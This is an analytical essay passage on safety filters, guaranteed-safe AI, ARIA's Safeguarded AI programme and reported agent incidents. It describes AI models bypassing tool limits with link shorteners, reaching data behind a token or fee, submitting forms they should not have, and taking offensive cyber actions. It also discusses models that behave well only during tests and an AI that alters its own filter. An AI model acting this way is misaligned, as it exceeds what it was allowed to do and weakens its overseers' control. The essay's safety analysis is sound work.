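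In 2020 Hubinger asked from whose point of view a failure counts as an accident. From the agent's point of view, an accident is a failure it didn't intend, so preventing accidents just means making the agent better at achieving its goals. Hubinger regarded that as a problem of capability rather than safety, and argued that safe exploration research was better understood as reducing the downsides of exploring across episodes. This matters most when a system learns during deployment and might crash a real car to get more data about crashes.

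Shah agreed that the usual definition makes little sense for powerful AI, because it takes the viewpoint of an engineer outside the system. That viewpoint is useful for a self-driving car, since the engineer's knowledge can guide training, as in Shah's example of shielding. Hubinger also treated constraints as part of the objective, which would make constrained training mostly a way of specifying goals, and so open to the earlier criticism about specification.

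Ray expected the boundaries between episodes to fade, because people learn without them. The two kinds of exploration would then merge into one, which Ray was content to call safe exploration. Ray also expected a continuous scale to replace the sharp line between accidents and everything else. A robot arm that crashes into a table has had an accident, but its owner would also like to avoid movements that wear out its joints. Ray joked that current methods teach an agent not to run into a wall by having it run into one millions of times, so for now anything that lets agents learn from less data probably makes exploration safer too.

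Hubinger did not object to merging the two kinds of exploration, but thought the original problem would remain because an agent with its own goal would still explore only to serve that goal. Shah thought that even without episodes, exploration that training rewards would still differ from exploration that it doesn't.

Part of this disagreement was about words, but Hubinger's main point holds. An agent can finish training without an accident and still have the wrong goal. Safety Gym could not have tested this because, as Shah noted, its policies are too simple to have goals of their own. Anyone who thinks the main danger is a capable agent with a bad goal has good reason to expect little from safer exploration alone. This reasoning doesn't apply to a safety filter, which checks an agent's actions whatever its goal.

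### What a filter would need on the web

A filter needs a description of the state, a model of how actions change it, a failure set, and a fallback. A language model that uses the web on someone's behalf is a good test of how far these ideas extend, because some web tasks are very simple and others involve much of the outside world.

Pandya and colleagues tested a simple case, a shopping agent with a $50 budget and five removals. The filter's input is a text version of the page, usually 500 to 900 tokens long.

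Suppose the cart holds eight items priced at $40, $35, $30, $25, $20, $18, $16 and $12. If the agent removes the five most expensive, $46 remains and the cart is within budget. If it removes the $12 item first, its other four removals can only bring the total down to $54. Nobody has paid yet, so nothing has gone wrong, but the agent can no longer meet the budget. It has left the safe set, like a car that is too close to a wall to stop. For this task, a few lines of ordinary code could calculate the safe set exactly.

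The table compares this agent with a robot in a corridor and with an agent that can use any website.

| | Robot in a corridor | Shopping agent | Agent on the open web |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | position and speed | items, prices and removals left | every site, account and person its actions could affect |
| Dynamics | equations of motion | removing an item lowers the total by its price | other organisations' software and people's reactions |
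| Failure set | contact with the wall | total above $50 at checkout | fraud, unauthorised access, lost data and harms nobody has listed |
| Fallback | brake | remove the most expensive item | usually stop and ask a person |

On the open web, the filter would have serious difficulty predicting what an action will do. Clicking a "submit" button might save a draft, place an order or send a complaint to an official. The filter has no access to the code that decides this, and the site's owner may change that code at any time. Unlike Pandya and colleagues' filter, it also usually wouldn't have a reliable simulator to learn from.

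The failure set is even harder to define. Whether an agent should submit a form can depend on whether its user wanted that and whether the answers are true, and the page may not show either. *Human-AI Safety*, by Andrea Bajcsy of Carnegie Mellon University and Jaime Fisac of Princeton, proposes to define failure as any state, such as injury or financial ruin, that violates a person's critical needs. The AI often can't observe such states directly, so the filter has to work with the situations in which the AI judges that harm may have happened.

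Bajcsy and Fisac list four possible sources for the rules. Designers can write some in advance, and a model may already have learned others as common sense, such as not putting metal in a microwave. Users can state their own needs, such as an allergy, or the AI can infer them from users' behaviour. The paper's evidence that models have enough common sense for this is a handful of conversations with GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. Even a model that recognises most hazards would leave some out of the failure set.

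A fallback is easier to provide for a web agent than for a car, because the agent can usually stop without causing harm. There are exceptions, such as an agent halfway through moving files between two accounts. Ray and colleagues rejected reversibility as a general definition of safety because it rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones. An agent limited to actions it can undo could not send an email or file a tax return, and people will want agents to do both. A filter could ask for approval before each irreversible action, but too many requests would again be a problem.

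Filters therefore look practical on the web when the rule concerns something software can count or list, such as money spent or sites visited. An agent that may read ten approved sites and submit nothing is easy to supervise, but it is much less useful than the assistants companies want to sell. A filter for an unrestricted agent would have to estimate the state, the dynamics and the failure set at once, and nobody has shown how to reliably bound the combined error.

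### A filter need not trust its policy

The strongest case for filters in advanced AI is that they might contain a system whose goals nobody has been able to check. Bajcsy and Fisac prove a general version of this claim. Their theorem assumes that a monitor accurately predicts whether the fallback would keep the system safe after a proposed action, that the interaction starts in a state the monitor classifies as safe, and that the person behaves within a range the designers have allowed for. Under these conditions, the filtered system never enters the failure set, whatever the AI's ordinary policy proposes. As with predictive filters, a poor fallback leads to more interventions but doesn't break the guarantee.

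In one of their examples, a child at home without adults asks a chatbot how to make popcorn. Telling the child to put the kernels in a bowl does no immediate harm, but the bowl might be metal, and a few messages later the child might put it in the microwave. A filter that accounted for everything the child could plausibly do would change the earlier message to specify a microwave-safe bowl. It wouldn't need an estimate of how likely the child was to pick a metal one.

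The filter partly addresses Hubinger's worry because it could limit what an agent with a bad goal can do, though it doesn't correct the goal.

The theorem's failure set, however, consists of situations that the AI itself judges harmful, so the theorem's conditions can all hold while a harm the AI doesn't recognise occurs. In the design that Bajcsy and Fisac sketch, the filter also reads the internal state of the model it supervises, so it relies on that model's understanding of the situation, though not on its choices. Pandya and colleagues' ReGuard avoids this dependence by using a separate small model, which may understand less.

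Bajcsy and Fisac expect their method to provide only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, because its components are learned approximations. Such assurances leave room for very rare disasters. They also say that unauthorised parties must be unable to remove or alter the filter. If the AI under supervision is good at hacking, it could itself be one of those parties.

They are more optimistic that filters will improve as AI does, because better models are better at predicting people and recognising hazards. That seems likely, but the policy the filter has to contain will also improve.

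### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues make a broader proposal with a similar structure. They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts:

- a world model, which describes how the system's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it won't

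The AI itself can remain a black box. For an AI that screens orders for synthetic DNA, for instance, the world model would relate sequences to disease and the specification would rule out sequences useful for making pathogens. While a system runs, monitors would check whether the world still matches the model, and a backup would take over if it didn't, much as in run-time assurance for aircraft.

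Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide this level of confidence. OpenAI and outside testers examined ChatGPT's model for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. A deceptive system might also recognise a test and behave well only during the test.

They raise the obvious objection themselves: the world may be too complicated to model accurately enough. Their first reply is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong at each of $n$ steps, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least

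$$(1-\epsilon)^n .$$

This is a sound way to account for error, but the guarantee weakens quickly over long tasks. With an error probability of one in a thousand per step, the guarantee falls to 37 per cent after 1,000 steps. Raising it to 99.9 per cent would require an error probability of about one in a million per step, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish such a figure for a model of human behaviour.

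Their second reply is that an AI can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and if it can do that, accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a plan needs accurate predictions along only one route to its goal, whereas a safety guarantee has to cover every route the system might take. The accurate model might also exist only inside the AI, in a form nobody can inspect.

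They also reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, and regulators could then challenge those assumptions, although explicit assumptions can still be wrong.

People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and easy to interpret, so they suggest specifying a set of things a person might do and checking safety against all of them. Shielding uses the same approach for its environment and has the same trade-off. Enlarging the set makes it less likely to leave out real behaviour, but can rule out almost every useful action.

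They concede that specifications have a similar problem. A specification such as "never give harmful advice" would need a very detailed world model, and people disagree about what counts as harm. They see better near-term prospects in narrow devices, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens.

### What became of Safeguarded AI

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding an attempt to put these ideas into practice through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple launched. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, in the hope of building a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that verify what it does.

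In late 2025 the programme cancelled the part that would have developed specialised AI systems for this way of working. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving faster than expected and would soon have many of the required abilities. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

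It also dropped a planned funding round for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment, although existing projects will finish. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the new priority is cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects that use AI to help prove that software and hardware are secure. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android phones.

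Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. She explains in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Physical systems such as power grids remain a longer-term goal, and the plan still describes controllers with a run-time monitor and a backup.

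The stated reasons for the new focus were the speed of AI progress and the political outlook, so the change does not show that the original idea failed. But the new focus fits the lesson of the web-agent test. A program's state is the contents of its memory, its dynamics follow from the rules of the programming language, and engineers can often write down what it must never do. Proof is therefore far more practical for programs than for an AI that advises people or runs errands for them.

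The programme's approach doesn't require blind trust in the AI agents that write the proofs, but Ammann notes that how much they can help still depends on how aligned and reliable they are.

### Agents that act on real systems

Ray and colleagues expected the limits of simulators to push AI developers towards training systems directly in the real world. Agents that use the internet make it harder to confine mistakes to a simulator.

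Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour by the company's Claude models:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid limits on its tool for fetching web pages

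Some cases involved websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the effects were minimal and that it informed each agency. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it disclosed in July and September. Those incidents occurred in tests deliberately run without the models' normal cyber safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In one of them, an outside organisation's test environment had internet access by mistake.

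The earlier incidents are hard to classify as either accidents or the result of bad intentions. In its September assessment, Anthropic edited the record of one incident to make it clearer to the model, Claude Mythos 5, that it was not in a simulation. The model still took offensive actions, while acknowledging that real harm had become more likely. Yet the models kept to the exercises they had been given, and in some cases tried to stop. The offensive actions were not an accident by Hubinger's definition, because the model knew what it was doing, but they plainly were one from the viewpoint Shah described, that of an engineer outside the system. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

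A safety filter with a simple rule might have prevented some of the October cases. If the limit on the fetching tool concerned which addresses it could open, a filter could have checked where each shortened link led. Another could have blocked every form on a live site, including legitimate ones. Access to data behind a token or fee is harder to filter, because the filter would have to determine whether the agent had permission.

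Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks whether a model in a test environment is aggressively probing that environment, trying to escape from it or unexpectedly gaining internet access. If so, the system blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Like the filters that control engineers build, it has a monitor, a rule for intervening and a fallback, and stopping is a reasonable fallback for a test. But its monitor is a learned classifier that doesn't rely on a proven safe set. Because it targets escapes, it might also miss an agent submitting the wrong form on a site it was allowed to visit.

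The October cases arose in evaluations and internal use, not in training, so none of them is unsafe exploration in the strict sense. Limiting the expected cost of each policy during learning would not have protected the websites directly, though it might have produced a more careful model. A filter, by contrast, works the same way during and after learning.

Side effects can also happen during training. The developers of ROME, an AI agent, reported that during reinforcement learning it took actions on their computer systems that its tasks didn't call for. This is much closer to the problem that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016, although their example was a cleaning robot rather than a software agent.

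Keeping agents in closed environments is the simplest protection during training and testing, and Anthropic's decision to cut web access is a step in that direction. But a copy of the web can't reproduce everything an agent will meet after release. The more developers need their agents to practice in realistic conditions, the stronger the case for methods that make mistakes on real systems rare.
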